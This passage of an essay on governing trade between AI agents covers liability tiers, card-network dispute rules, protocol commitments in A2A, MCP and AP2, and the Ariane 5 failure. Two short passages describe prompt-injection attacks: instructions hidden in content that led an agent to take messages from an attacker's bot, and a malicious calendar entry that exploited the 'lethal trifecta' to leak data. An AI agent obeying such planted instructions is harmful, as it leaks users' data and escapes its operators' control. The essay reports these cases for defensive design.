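| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | That organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework for what passes between them |
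| Open | No common authority | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary groups for their members |

In the federated tier, the participants can write the rules together or a marketplace can set them. The retailer's purchase fit this tier only loosely, because integrator C connected the two agents without putting them under common rules. If the agents traded through a marketplace, it would supply those rules.

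The framework leaves some controls to the agreement between the firms. The firms agree on a common vocabulary, which would have prevented the misread coffee order, commit to testing their agents together, and decide in advance whose reading of a disputed term is authoritative. Without that last clause, each firm can insist that its own agent acted correctly, and the dispute stalls.

Other controls belong in the shared infrastructure, which can reject messages in the wrong format, link every agent to a verified firm, host the joint tests and keep a log that no participant can alter unnoticed. It can also ration a shared resource. Reid and colleagues think voluntary restraint fails to limit the use of such a resource, because a firm that tells its agents to hold back loses out to firms that don't.

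A cooling-off period is another of these controls. In one of their examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, closes a deal above the new limit. A cooling-off period would let the buyer cancel the deal. It would do less for the retailer, which could cancel the order at $23 but would still owe its customers 1,000 units at $20.

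Reid and colleagues present these controls as options and leave each organisation to weigh the drawbacks. There is little experience yet to show which controls are worth adopting.

### Infrastructure and governed markets

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call for more work on the systems around AI agents, whereas most safety research tries to improve the agents themselves. They compare improving an agent to driver training, and the systems around it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which change the conditions in which everyone drives. They give these systems three functions.

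The first is attribution, which connects an agent's actions to a person or company. The identity doesn't have to be public, and a trusted intermediary could reveal it only when somebody takes legal action. The second is shaping interactions, for example through "commitment devices" that enforce promises between agents. The wholesaler's agent might lock up a deposit that goes to the retailer if a quote lapses early. The third is response, which covers reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions.

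These tools differ in how many firms must adopt them for them to be useful. A firm can benefit from a way to undo its own agent's mistakes even if no other firm has one, but an agent's ID is useless until other parties recognise it. A platform operator can solve that problem by refusing entry to agents without an ID. This power to require adoption is a better argument for having the operator set and enforce the rules than the benefits of any single tool.

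In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) go further and propose whole markets designed for agents. Their main worry is that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents that no firm intended to build. Their proposal has four layers: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They expect no single layer to suffice, and the combination is robust only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

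In their design, the market is separate from the open internet and real financial systems. Agents get outside data through vetted gateways, and a person checks outputs such as payments before they take effect. This check would have stopped the retailer's agent from reselling at a loss if the person had noticed the old price. But it would also have removed the reason for connecting the agents, which was to buy without a person in between. Insulation makes sense against the danger Tomašev and colleagues fear. For ordinary inventory purchases, a marketplace could borrow their audit records and reputation scores and let small orders through without human review.

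### How the card networks moved the cost of fraud

Payment cards show how an operator can change behaviour without investigating who was careless. In the United States, the bank that issued a card used to bear most losses when a criminal copied its magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop. A chip is much harder to copy, but it prevents this fraud only if the bank puts it in the card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. A shop would have had little reason to spend, say, $300 on a terminal that prevented $500 of fraud, because the bank would have saved the $500.

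In October 2015, the major card networks changed who paid for counterfeit cards in American shops. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, the loss moved to the shop's side. Otherwise, it generally stayed with the bank. A shop without a chip terminal now faced the $500 loss itself, so spending $300 on a terminal made sense.

The rule depends on only two facts, whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it. A marketplace could treat quotes the same way by offering a system for signing them with an expiry time. If the purchasing agent can check signed quotes but the sales agent sends unsigned ones, the wholesaler bears the loss from an expired price. If the sales agent signs its quotes and the purchasing agent ignores the expiry time, the retailer bears it. If neither has adopted the system, the loss stays with the retailer, which incurred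 it. The retailer therefore gains by adopting the system first, and once it has, the wholesaler gains by adopting it too.

But a liability shift works only for failures that the technology addresses. Chips did not prevent fraud in online sales, where nobody inserts a card. For those sales, the networks use 3-D Secure, in which the bank asks the customer to confirm the purchase. Completing this check moves liability for fraud from the merchant to the bank. Agents often cannot complete it because they lack the device data and biometrics it relies on, according to FBT Gibbons' legal analysis of the networks' rules, *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*.

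### Who pays when an agent buys with a card

Card networks are now adapting to agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April. The framework requires identity checks and a "token", a card-number substitute that Visa binds to one agent. In the spring, FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public processing rules; Mastercard deals with them through separate programmes.

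Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes what happens when a customer disputes such a purchase and asks the bank to reverse the payment.

| How the agent paid | What the cardholder claims | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Through a network's agent programme, with a token | "I never authorised this" | The issuing bank |
| By entering card details at checkout | "I never authorised this" | The merchant, unless 3-D Secure was completed |
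| Either way | The agent bought the wrong item or quantity | The merchant, unless it can show that the order matched the instructions and the listing |

The first two rows extend the old liability shift, since a merchant that accepts the more secure method is better protected. The third row is closer to the retailer's problem, and the networks have settled much less about it. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* describes an agent that is told to spend under $500 at travel merchants and books a flight the user didn't want. The card was valid and the merchant did its job. To resolve the dispute, somebody would need to know what the user asked for and how the agent interpreted it.

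Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 require registered agent providers to get the cardholder's consent, buy only within the cardholder's criteria and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider from the programme. But rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the provider's agent does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The rules contain no separate procedure for disputes over agents, and Visa has not told banks how much weight to give rule 4.1.23.10.

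No card-network rule makes the firm behind the agent pay for a disputed purchase, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet terms say OpenAI does not fund refunds unless the law requires it. The chip rule put the loss on whichever side could have fixed the weakness. The current arrangement does this poorly because neither the cardholder nor the merchant can retrain an agent.

American Express went further than the other two for its customers in April 2026, when it promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* also reports this commitment. The announcement doesn't mention merchants, so it is unclear whether American Express will absorb the cost or pass it on to them.

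Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants and gains from alarming them, but others in the industry agree that the rules are unfinished. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* finds that how liability is divided between merchant, bank and agent platform is largely unresolved for disputes that go beyond plain fraud. Visa says the industry still needs liability frameworks for purchases made without a human present. The British Treasury consulted on agentic payments until 6 October and, according to Chargeflow, had published no response by mid-November.

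Visa has moved faster on testing. Its Visa Agentic Ready programme lets banks try out agent purchases with live cards and real merchants. These are joint tests of the kind Reid and colleagues recommend, but they mainly check enrolment, authentication and authorisation, so an agent could pass them all and still book the wrong flight.

### Operators have interests too

An operator's income may depend on the rules it writes for its members. A marketplace that takes a 10% commission earns more when sellers' agents push prices up, so it, like the sellers, has little reason to look for the cause. An operator that sells security technology can also use a liability shift to make its members bear losses until they buy it. Reid and colleagues leave market failures out of their scope and treat a platform that runs its own agents as one more participant. That is too generous to the platform, because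 no other participant decides the disputes.

Card networks already have considerable power over merchants. In the United States, the European Union and some other regions, Visa's monitoring programme applies to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month if these reach 1.5% of their online sales. Disputes caused by agents count like any others. Chargeflow works through an invented merchant with a dispute rate of 0.6% on ordinary orders. If agents place a fifth of its orders and customers dispute 6% of those, the overall rate is

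0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 1.68%

The merchant could cross the line because of mistakes made by agents it neither built nor chose.

Members can limit this power by writing the rules jointly or by naming outside arbitrators, and Reid and colleagues suggest arbitrators for high-value deals. But they also want automatic brakes that slow or stop trading when agents drain a resource too quickly, with the trigger kept secret so that agents cannot game it. A retailer's order could then get stuck even though the retailer had followed every rule it could read.

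### Where nobody is in charge

In the open tier, no operator sets the rules. An agent may find a seller on the web, and neither firm can make the other join a platform or scheme. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who host their agents themselves have no comparable issuer. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. Reputation scores are unreliable if one owner can use many agents to pose as satisfied customers.

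Reid and colleagues hope that voluntary groups will fill some of the gap. They point to Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates for secure websites and became nearly universal without the power to force anyone to use it. Nobody has built an equivalent for agents, partly because nobody has the funding or standing to do it. Even with one, an operator could halt trading only on its own platform, and stopping a fault that had spread through several marketplaces would require all of them to halt together.

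Rules are also hard to enforce when a member's agent leaves the platform. Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs used instructions hidden in content to make an agent open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker's bot. A seller could draw an agent away without an attack by offering a discount for completing the order elsewhere, and the marketplace would then have no record of the quote. Outsiders, such as customers whose orders the retailer cancels, also get nothing under the marketplace's rules unless the members agree to compensate them.

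These objections limit the view to marketplaces, where the operator is better placed than any single developer to require an expiry time on every quote. When agents deal with each other outside a marketplace, someone else has to be responsible.

### Paying for losses that no member caused

Even when the rules are good and every firm obeys them, somebody can still lose money. The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner address a similar case in their book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Their first regime would make a firm liable for an autonomous algorithm's wrongful decision, much as an employer is liable for an employee's. The second covers people and algorithms that act so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions. The third covers harm from many interconnected algorithms when nobody can trace the damage to one of them, and it would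 compensate the victim from a fund financed by the industry.

The empty warehouse only partly fits this third regime. The marketplace could easily trace the loss by listing every order that used up the stock, but none of those orders was wrongful. The reason for a fund still applies, because all the members gain from fast trading between agents, while the loss falls on whichever firm happens to order last.

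Suppose the marketplace handles 200,000 purchases a year, and one in 2,000 ends in a loss of this kind, averaging $3,000. The fund would pay out 100 × $3,000 = $300,000 a year, or $1.50 a purchase. But developers would have less reason to make their agents buy before reselling if everyone else paid for the losses. The operator could charge a higher levy on agents that sell first, or have the retailer cover the first few hundred dollars of each loss.

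A fund also needs someone to decide who contributes and which losses it covers. A marketplace has a list of members and a record of their sales, so it can do both. On the open web, a legislature would have to define by law who contributes and find a way to collect from firms that may be anonymous or abroad. The fund is therefore easiest to set up where an operator already exists.

### The four variants on a marketplace

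Suppose the retailer and the wholesaler trade on a marketplace that requires an expiry time on every quote and sets it to 24 hours if the field is left blank.

In variant 1, nobody had stated the 24 hours, but the sales agent now has to put something in the field. If it gives one hour and the purchasing agent ignores this, the retailer bears the $3,000 and can try to recover it from developer A. If it leaves the field blank, the wholesaler owes the full $5,000, because the default made the $18 price binding. If the operator had never thought about expiry times, the retailer would be no better off than before. It is reasonable to expect an operator to foresee a problem this common, but not every assumption in every member's agent.

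Variant 2 has the same outcome. Developer A's documentation no longer matters between the two traders, because both accepted the marketplace's terms when they joined.

An operator does best in variant 3. It holds the quote and both timestamps, so it can order the wholesaler to pay $5,000 the same day and take the money from a deposit if the wholesaler refuses or has gone bankrupt. The wholesaler must then recover the money from developer B under whatever agreement they have. The operator can act against B directly only if developers have to register their agents, in which case it can suspend the faulty version for all of B's customers.

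In variant 4, the operator could prevent the loss by requiring every quote to reserve the stock until the quote expires. The wholesaler might still sell the same units through another marketplace, whose orders this operator cannot see. If the operator's rules allow quotes "subject to stock", the fund covers the retailer's $3,000 loss, minus any share the rules assign to the retailer. Without a fund, the retailer bears the loss, as it did when each developer was responsible only for its own interface contract.

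## Whether agent protocols should carry machine-checkable commitments

A marketplace operator can require an expiry time on every quote. Nobody can require one on the open web, but the protocol that two agents share could provide a field for it. Developer B could then publish, in a form that a program can read, how long its sales agent's quotes hold, and developer A's purchasing agent could check the entry before reselling anything. That entry would be a behavioural commitment, which is a published promise about how an agent will act rather than what it can do. A commitment is machine-checkable if a program can decide from available records whether the agent kept it.

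### What the protocols carry now

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets one firm's agent hand work to another's. Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers (Ghumare, 2026). An agent that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that other agents fetch before sending it work. The specification requires every card to give the agent's name, description, version, network addresses, data formats, capabilities and skills.

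"Capabilities" here are features of the protocol, such as whether the agent can send notifications while it works. Ghumare calls them "a promise, not a wish list", because an agent whose card doesn't declare notifications must answer any request for them with a particular error. Another program can quickly test this. A2A therefore carries some machine-checkable promises, but they cover only how an agent uses A2A.

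Skills describe the work itself and are defined much more loosely. Each has an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, with optional example requests, and the specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". The wholesaler's card could list a skill named "quote prices" with the tag "wholesale". Developer B could state in the skill's description that quotes hold for 24 hours, but the purchasing agent would need a language model to interpret the sentence, and another seller might word the same promise differently.

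A2A also follows a principle of opaque execution, which means agents work together using what they declare and exchange, without revealing their plans, reasoning or tools. This keeps B's pricing method private, but developer A can see only B's declarations and the sales agent's messages.

Developers can add to A2A through extensions, each with its own web-style identifier. An extension can carry its own data on the card, in messages or in results. The specification's examples add citations and locations. If an agent marks an extension as required, other agents must understand and comply with it. An extension could therefore carry a promise about quotes without any change to the core protocol.

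The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects an agent to tools such as the wholesaler's stock database. A server offers the tools, and a client calls them on the agent's behalf. The server may attach annotations that describe each tool's behaviour.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
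| idempotentHint | The client can safely repeat the same call | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True |

These defaults describe the worst case, so a server gains nothing by leaving the hints out. But a server could still mark a tool as read-only when the tool deletes the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The programmers' documentation in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* is stricter and advises clients never to base decisions about a tool on an untrusted server's annotations.

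During the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The reviewers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and leaving each client to decide how much weight to give it. In practice, most clients trust whatever servers the user has installed.

MCP has stricter rules for the form of results. A server may publish an output schema, which describes the fields in a tool's answer, and must then return results that match it. The wholesaler's quote tool could have a schema that requires a price, a currency and a "valid until" time. The purchasing agent's client could reject a quote that lacked one of these, but it could not tell from the schema whether the wholesaler would honour the quote until that time. For a very similar promise, how long a server keeps data,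 MCP's documentation recommends a prose statement in the tool's description. Its example is a shopping basket that expires after 24 hours of inactivity.

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adds signed records called mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises the payment and goes to the payment firms. When the user won't be present for the purchase, each mandate starts as "open" and contains the user's conditions. It becomes "closed" once the agent has a specific purchase that meets them.

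In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A program can easily check the number of tickets and the total price against the closed mandate, but it cannot check "close to the main stage" until somebody translates that into rows or seat numbers. AP2 deals with some of this vagueness by requiring the agent to repeat its understanding of the request for the user to approve, and by letting an unsure merchant ask the user to confirm.

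These mandates limit what the buyer's agent may do, but the retailer's trouble came from the seller. An open mandate with a ceiling of $18 a unit would have stopped the purchasing agent from ordering at $23, but by then the agent had already sold 1,000 units to the retailer's customers. AP2 also requires the merchant to sign the cart, which signals that the merchant will fulfil it and is closer to developer B's promise. A cart signed at $18 before the resale would have protected the retailer if the wholesaler had also committed to keeping the offer open.

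### What a signature proves

A developer using A2A can sign their agent's Agent Card, though the specification doesn't require it. The developer's software converts the card to a standard form, so that the same contents always produce the same string, and computes a signature from that string with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the card's contents have changed since it was signed.

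This protects against shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where other agents send their work. But an attacker can also write a new card and sign it with a new key. Ghumare therefore separates integrity from identity in the second part of the guide. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key published exactly this text. The reader still has to find out which firm holds the key and decide whether to deal with it.

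Even a reputable firm's signature doesn't make the signed text true. Developer B could sign a card on Monday promising 24-hour quotes and switch to hourly repricing on Tuesday, and the signature would remain valid. It would still help the retailer, because B could no longer deny having made the promise. Mandates have the same limit. PayPal describes them as giving merchants "dispute-grade evidence", but they show only what the user authorised, not whether the agent understood what the user wanted. AP2's stated aim is only to supply evidence that helps payment networks work out who is accountable.

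### The 24-hour promise as a record

Developer B's promise could look like this. A working version would use codes and numbers instead of sentences.

```
promise      developer B, to any buyer that holds a signed quote
predicate    the sales agent accepts an order at the quoted price
             if it arrives within 24 hours of the quote
conditions   the order is for no more units than the quote
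version      sales agent 4.2
expiry       covers quotes issued up to 31 December 2026
evidence     signed quote, signed order, time-stamped receipt
remedy       (price charged - price quoted) x units ordered
```

The predicate and conditions correspond to the guarantee and assumptions of an interface contract. Together they give a program a simple test. If *t* is the time between quote and order, *q* the number of units and *p* the price, then

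t ≤ 24 hours and q(order) ≤ q(quote) ⇒ p(charged) ≤ p(quote)

Suppose the sales agent quotes $18 per unit for 1,000 units at 9 a.m. and charges $23 per unit when the order arrives at 2 p.m. The promise applies because five hours have passed and the quantity matches. B has broken it by charging more than the quoted price, and the remedy is ($23 − $18) × 1,000 = $5,000.

The version and expiry deal with updates. When B releases version 4.3 with hourly repricing, it has to publish a new record, but quotes from version 4.2 remain valid for their full 24 hours. If an update could also cancel open quotes, the promise would not protect the retailer against updates, which is the only reason the retailer needed it.

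Writing such a record properly exposes small gaps. If the sales agent refuses the order, for example, the remedy can't be calculated because there is no "price charged". A careful author would add a second formula based on the cost of buying the goods elsewhere. The record must also state whether B or the wholesaler pays, and it needs a legal agreement or a marketplace's rules behind it, because a file on a web server doesn't by itself oblige anyone to pay.

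On A2A, B could declare the extension on its card and attach the record to each quote. The sales agent should return the quote as an "artifact", A2A's term for a task's output, rather than a message. A2A's specification warns against relying on messages for critical information, and lets the agent doing the work decide which messages to keep in a task's history. On MCP, B could test the idea in the `_meta` field, which accepts custom entries. The Model Context Protocol blog recommends this kind of trial before anyone proposes a change to the standard, but ordinary clients ignore entries they don't recognise.

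### Who can check a promise

The quote promise is unusually easy to check because the two agents exchange all the information needed. Other promises depend on facts that only one side can see or that neither side records.

| Grade | Example of a promise | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable by the counterparty | Quotes hold for 24 hours | The messages between the two agents |
| Checkable by an auditor | Quotes hold for 24 hours while stock lasts | Both sides' logs, including the wholesaler's stock records |
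| Not observable from either side | The sales agent never raises a price because a buyer seems desperate | Tests of the agent, or attestation of what it runs |

Adding a condition to a promise can change who is able to check it. If B adds "while stock lasts", as in variant 4, and then refuses an order, the purchasing agent cannot tell whether the stock has really run out. An auditor could compare the time of the refusal with the wholesaler's stock records and other buyers' orders. If B reserved the goods until the quote expired, the purchasing agent could check the promise again, but the wholesaler would have stock tied up in quotes that lead to no order.

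Promises that hold only most of the time also need an auditor, since one lapsed quote doesn't prove a breach. An auditor who pools the logs of 200 buyers with five quotes each can count how many of the 1,000 quotes lapsed.

A firm can check whether a promise was kept more easily than it can prove the result to somebody else. If the purchasing agent sends its order at 2 p.m., B could still claim that it never arrived. The record therefore includes a time-stamped receipt, preferably from a service that both firms accept. Audits across several firms are harder still. Ghumare notes that one request can pass through A2A to an agent that then calls tools through MCP, and each layer keeps its own records. Task identifiers help connect the A2A records, but the wholesaler's stock database may have recorded the same event under another number. Even complete logs may not reliably identify the firm at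 fault.

A developer can support a promise that neither side can observe, such as the one about desperate buyers, in two ways. It can have the agent tested, for example by sending thousands of requests that differ only in how urgent they sound and comparing the prices. It can also provide attestation, in which hardware or an outside party confirms which software is running. The two work best together because a test report covers only one version of an agent, and attestation can show that this version is the one in use. But if the agent calls another company's language model over the internet, attestation of the agent's own software doesn't cover that model, which is the part most likely to react to a desperate buyer.

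Most MCP annotations fall into the two harder grades, which explains much of the distrust of them. A client that calls a supposedly read-only tool sees the answer but can't see whether the tool changed files on the server. The purchasing agent can see every price it receives, so the weakness of MCP's annotations is a poor argument against a commitment about quotes.

### What became of earlier attempts

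Computer scientists had a version of this dispute in the 1990s, when they designed languages for messages between agents. Under the rules of the language from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, an agent could "inform" another of a statement only if it believed the statement and intended the other to believe it. Munindar Singh objected in *Agent Communication Languages* (1998) that nobody could test compliance with such a rule, because a developer cannot inspect the beliefs and intentions of another vendor's agent.

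Singh wanted to define messages by their public, social meaning, including the commitments they create between agents. His later work writes a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)

In a commitment written C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome), the debtor owes the creditor the outcome if the condition is met. The quote would create C(developer B, retailer, order within 24 hours, price of $18). Anyone who could see the messages could then work out whether B's commitment was outstanding, honoured or broken.

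Researchers went on to build protocols around such commitments, but A2A does not use them. Singh's complaint doesn't apply to A2A, which attributes no beliefs to agents, but A2A tracks the state of a task, such as "working" or "completed", rather than what one firm owes another. An agent can report a task as "completed" even if it broke a promise about the price. The apparent reasons that an agent can now write out using a language model are no more reliable as evidence than they were in Singapore's hypothetical case, although they have made the older approach of attributing beliefs to agents look tempting again.

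Web services came closer to having a record like developer B's. *The WSLA Framework* (Keller and Ludwig, 2003) described IBM's Web Service Level Agreement language, which let a provider and a customer specify what quantity to measure, how to calculate it, who would measure it, and what would follow if the service fell short. They could also appoint outside firms to measure it. Under WS-Agreement, a 2007 standard from the Open Grid Forum, a guarantee could include a qualifying condition, an objective, and a penalty or reward, which make up much of what the record above contains.

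Neither became normal practice. Large cloud companies still publish their uptime promises as prose and generally expect customers to notice a breach and claim a credit. A provider has little reason to automate claims against itself, and this was probably a bigger obstacle than measurement, since uptime is fairly easy to measure. Many agent developers will also have little reason to automate claims against themselves.

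In *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (2013), Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp describe how to certify machines that will first be connected during use. For example, a tractor from one manufacturer may have to take speed commands from another manufacturer's baler. Before release, safety engineers approve a conditional certificate for each machine. Each certificate contains a range of guarantees, with conditions about the other machine and about evidence available during operation. When a farmer connects the two machines, their software checks these conditions and selects the strongest guarantee that holds. If a sensor later fails, the software switches to a weaker guarantee, and the machines may have to slow down or stop working together.

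Conditional certificates are still mostly confined to research projects. They suit agents that find their own partners, because the certificates are compared when the agents connect. But they rely on engineers who have examined each machine beforehand, whereas developer B would write its record alone. This difference matters a great deal for promises that neither side can observe, though little for the quote promise, which every buyer can check.

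### What the firms would gain

Before money was at stake, the purchasing agent could compare the 24 hours it needs with each seller's record. If a seller offered only one hour, the agent could buy first or go elsewhere. This check would have exposed the mismatch in variant 2. It would also help in variant 1 if the protocol required every seller to fill in the field, or required buyers to treat an empty field as no promise. MCP's cautious defaults are a good model for the second option.

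Matching records could also reveal dangerous combinations of capabilities. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data if an attacker hides instructions in something it reads, as researchers showed with a malicious calendar entry. If each tool declared which of the three it provides, a client could track them during a session and stop the agent, or ask the user, before the agent had all three. MCP's maintainers have received several proposals for this kind of metadata.

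When a loss occurs, the firms can base their arguments on a specific record. The card networks lack such a record for disputes over agents that bought the wrong thing. For example, an open mandate limited to two tickets under $1,000 would settle a dispute over a third ticket, but not a dispute over seats with a poor view.

The record also makes monitoring easy, because a program on the retailer's side can run the test on every order without a language model. After a hundred orders, the retailer would know how often B's agent met its commitments and could change supplier without proving anything in court. A developer that never intended to pay the remedy might still meet its commitments to keep the retailer's business.

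### Objections and replies

A record with a signature, a version number and a remedy looks authoritative, so buyers may trust it too much. Model Context Protocol's blog suggests a test for new annotations that reflects this worry. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, it is really a request for a contract, which belongs in the systems that control access or run the tool. This advice is sound for a tool that might delete files, because the user's firm may be able to block deletion. But developer A can't install anything that stops the wholesaler from raising a price. A can only detect the increase and make it costly, and a commitment helps with both.

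The danger of false assurance is therefore greatest when neither side can observe whether a promise is kept. A protocol could reduce this danger by requiring each record to state its grade. Where nobody could establish a breach, it could require a link to test results instead of a remedy. A seller could still publish ten easy promises to distract buyers from a missing one, so buyers would have to look for the promises they need instead of counting them.

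Claims can also become outdated, because developer B may change its agent without updating the record, or the company behind its language model may change the model without telling B. MCP partly addresses this for ordinary tool lists by letting a server attach a lifetime to a list (five minutes in the specification's example), after which the client should fetch it again. For quotes, attaching the promise to each quote is safer because no later update can alter it.

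B can also keep this promise without relying on the model's behaviour. Ordinary software can store each quoted price and apply it to any order that arrives in time, even if the model outputs a different price. Software can enforce many of the promises that a counterparty can check, because they concern outputs that a simple program can block or correct. It cannot enforce a promise about how the agent treats desperate buyers in this way, so B would need to repeat its tests after each change of model.

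B would give away few trade secrets, since it would publish how long a price lasts and not how it calculates the price. Conditions can reveal more. If a quote lapses because stock ran out, every buyer who receives the notice learns this, and so may a competitor posing as a buyer. A2A lets an agent show a fuller card only to parties that have identified themselves, and B could put sensitive terms on that card. An auditor could examine the stock records without passing them on. Public terms also make it easier for rival sellers to watch each other and settle on the same short quote period. Confidentiality between one buyer and one seller doesn't prevent that if the standard terms are public.

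Lawyers may advise developers to publish nothing. If B publishes the 24-hour promise and breaks it, the retailer has a clear claim for $5,000, whereas customers of a rival that published nothing would have to argue about what a sensible buyer could have expected. An honest developer would then face more claims than an evasive one with a worse agent. The record could limit the remedy, as a contract can. The protocol could also separate promises from disclosures, so that B could report that 3% of quotes lapsed early in last month's tests, labeled as a measurement, without guaranteeing any rate. Neither measure removes the advantage of silence unless buyers, marketplaces or the law penalize developers who leave the field empty.

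Large firms could also gain from a scheme like this. The Tool Annotations Interest Group, which discusses the Model Context Protocol's hints, includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic. According to the protocol's blog, such companies build both the software that reads annotations and the servers that supply them. That experience is useful, but they can also use it to favour promises they already keep. Audits would add to large firms' advantage. A $20,000 audit costs one cent a purchase for a seller that handles two million purchases a year, and $10 a purchase for one that handles 2,000.

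Promises that a counterparty can check give newcomers a way to earn trust without a famous name. An unknown wholesaler could publish 24-hour quotes at almost no cost, and any buyer could test the promise with a small order. Newcomers would lose this benefit if buyers insisted on audits for everything, so a protocol should not require an audit to publish a record.

There is therefore a good case for protocols to carry commitments that the counterparty can check, including the promise that would have saved the retailer. The case is weaker for promises that can only be checked with both sides' logs, until firms agree on what to record. If neither side can observe whether a promise is kept, the protocol should only point to tests or attestation, because a remedy that nobody can trigger would falsely reassure buyers.

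### What the standards bodies have proposed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into the security and identity of agents. Its early consultations covered how to protect agents from attack and how to identify and authorise them. The retailer needs to know who made a promise to hold them to it, but the commitment must also specify terms that identity and permission do not determine, such as how long a quote lasts.

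MCP's maintainers have similar priorities. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed five areas of work, including agent identity, messaging and better tools for programmers, but not behavioural commitments. MCP authorisation currently assumes that a person approves access in a browser, and the maintainers want servers to recognise agents that act for an absent user or pass narrower permissions to other agents. A separate group is working on Server Cards, which would let clients learn about a server before connecting to it. These cards could include a standing promise about quotes.

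The Tool Annotations Interest Group is the closest thing MCP has to a forum on behaviour. Its charter, published by Model Context Protocol, lists six proposals for new or changed annotations and includes the question of whether annotations should be able to change between calls or accompany individual answers. Quotes would need annotations on individual answers, since each quote has its own price and expiry time. However, the group can only recommend changes, which must then go through MCP's normal process. In November, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced a schedule of two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, so a proposal that misses one release may wait about six months for the next.

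The Model Context Protocol's maintainers promised in their July release notes that three protocol features they were retiring would keep working for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers who build on another firm's agent would benefit from similar notice before that agent's behaviour changes.

In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. Ghumare notes that A2A still lacks, among other things, a standard registry of agents and any shared meaning for skills, and that it leaves payment to separate protocols. The payment protocol AP2 has gone to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in, where two working groups will continue to develop it. Of these efforts, AP2 has come furthest towards machine-checkable commitments, because payment firms need to know exactly what a user approved.

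A trade association of wholesalers and their customers would not have to wait for any of these bodies. It could write the quote record as an A2A extension, publish it under its own web address and ask its members to support it. Adding that support would take developers some work. A2A's last upgrade, version 1.0, broke every program written to read the previous version's messages, and the project's JavaScript toolkit took four months to update. Adding a record with seven fields would be a much smaller change, but a purchasing agent would benefit only when buying from sellers that had adopted it.

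## Whether assumptions can be stated and breaches traced

The quote record is useful only if somebody realises that how long a quote stays valid matters and writes it down, and if the firms can later establish whose agent broke the promise. The four views depend on these two conditions to different degrees. If developers can list what their agents assume, it is fair to judge each developer by its published terms. If only someone who sees both agents can spot a mismatch, the integrator should answer for it. If nobody can trace a loss to one firm, the case for letting the retailer claim from any of them is stronger.

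### The assumption that destroyed Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of the software aligned this system before launch. On Ariane 4, that part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

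The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer format that could hold values only up to a limit. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the number below that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded it. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error, because the unit's designers expected errors to come from random hardware faults that a backup could cover. But the backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

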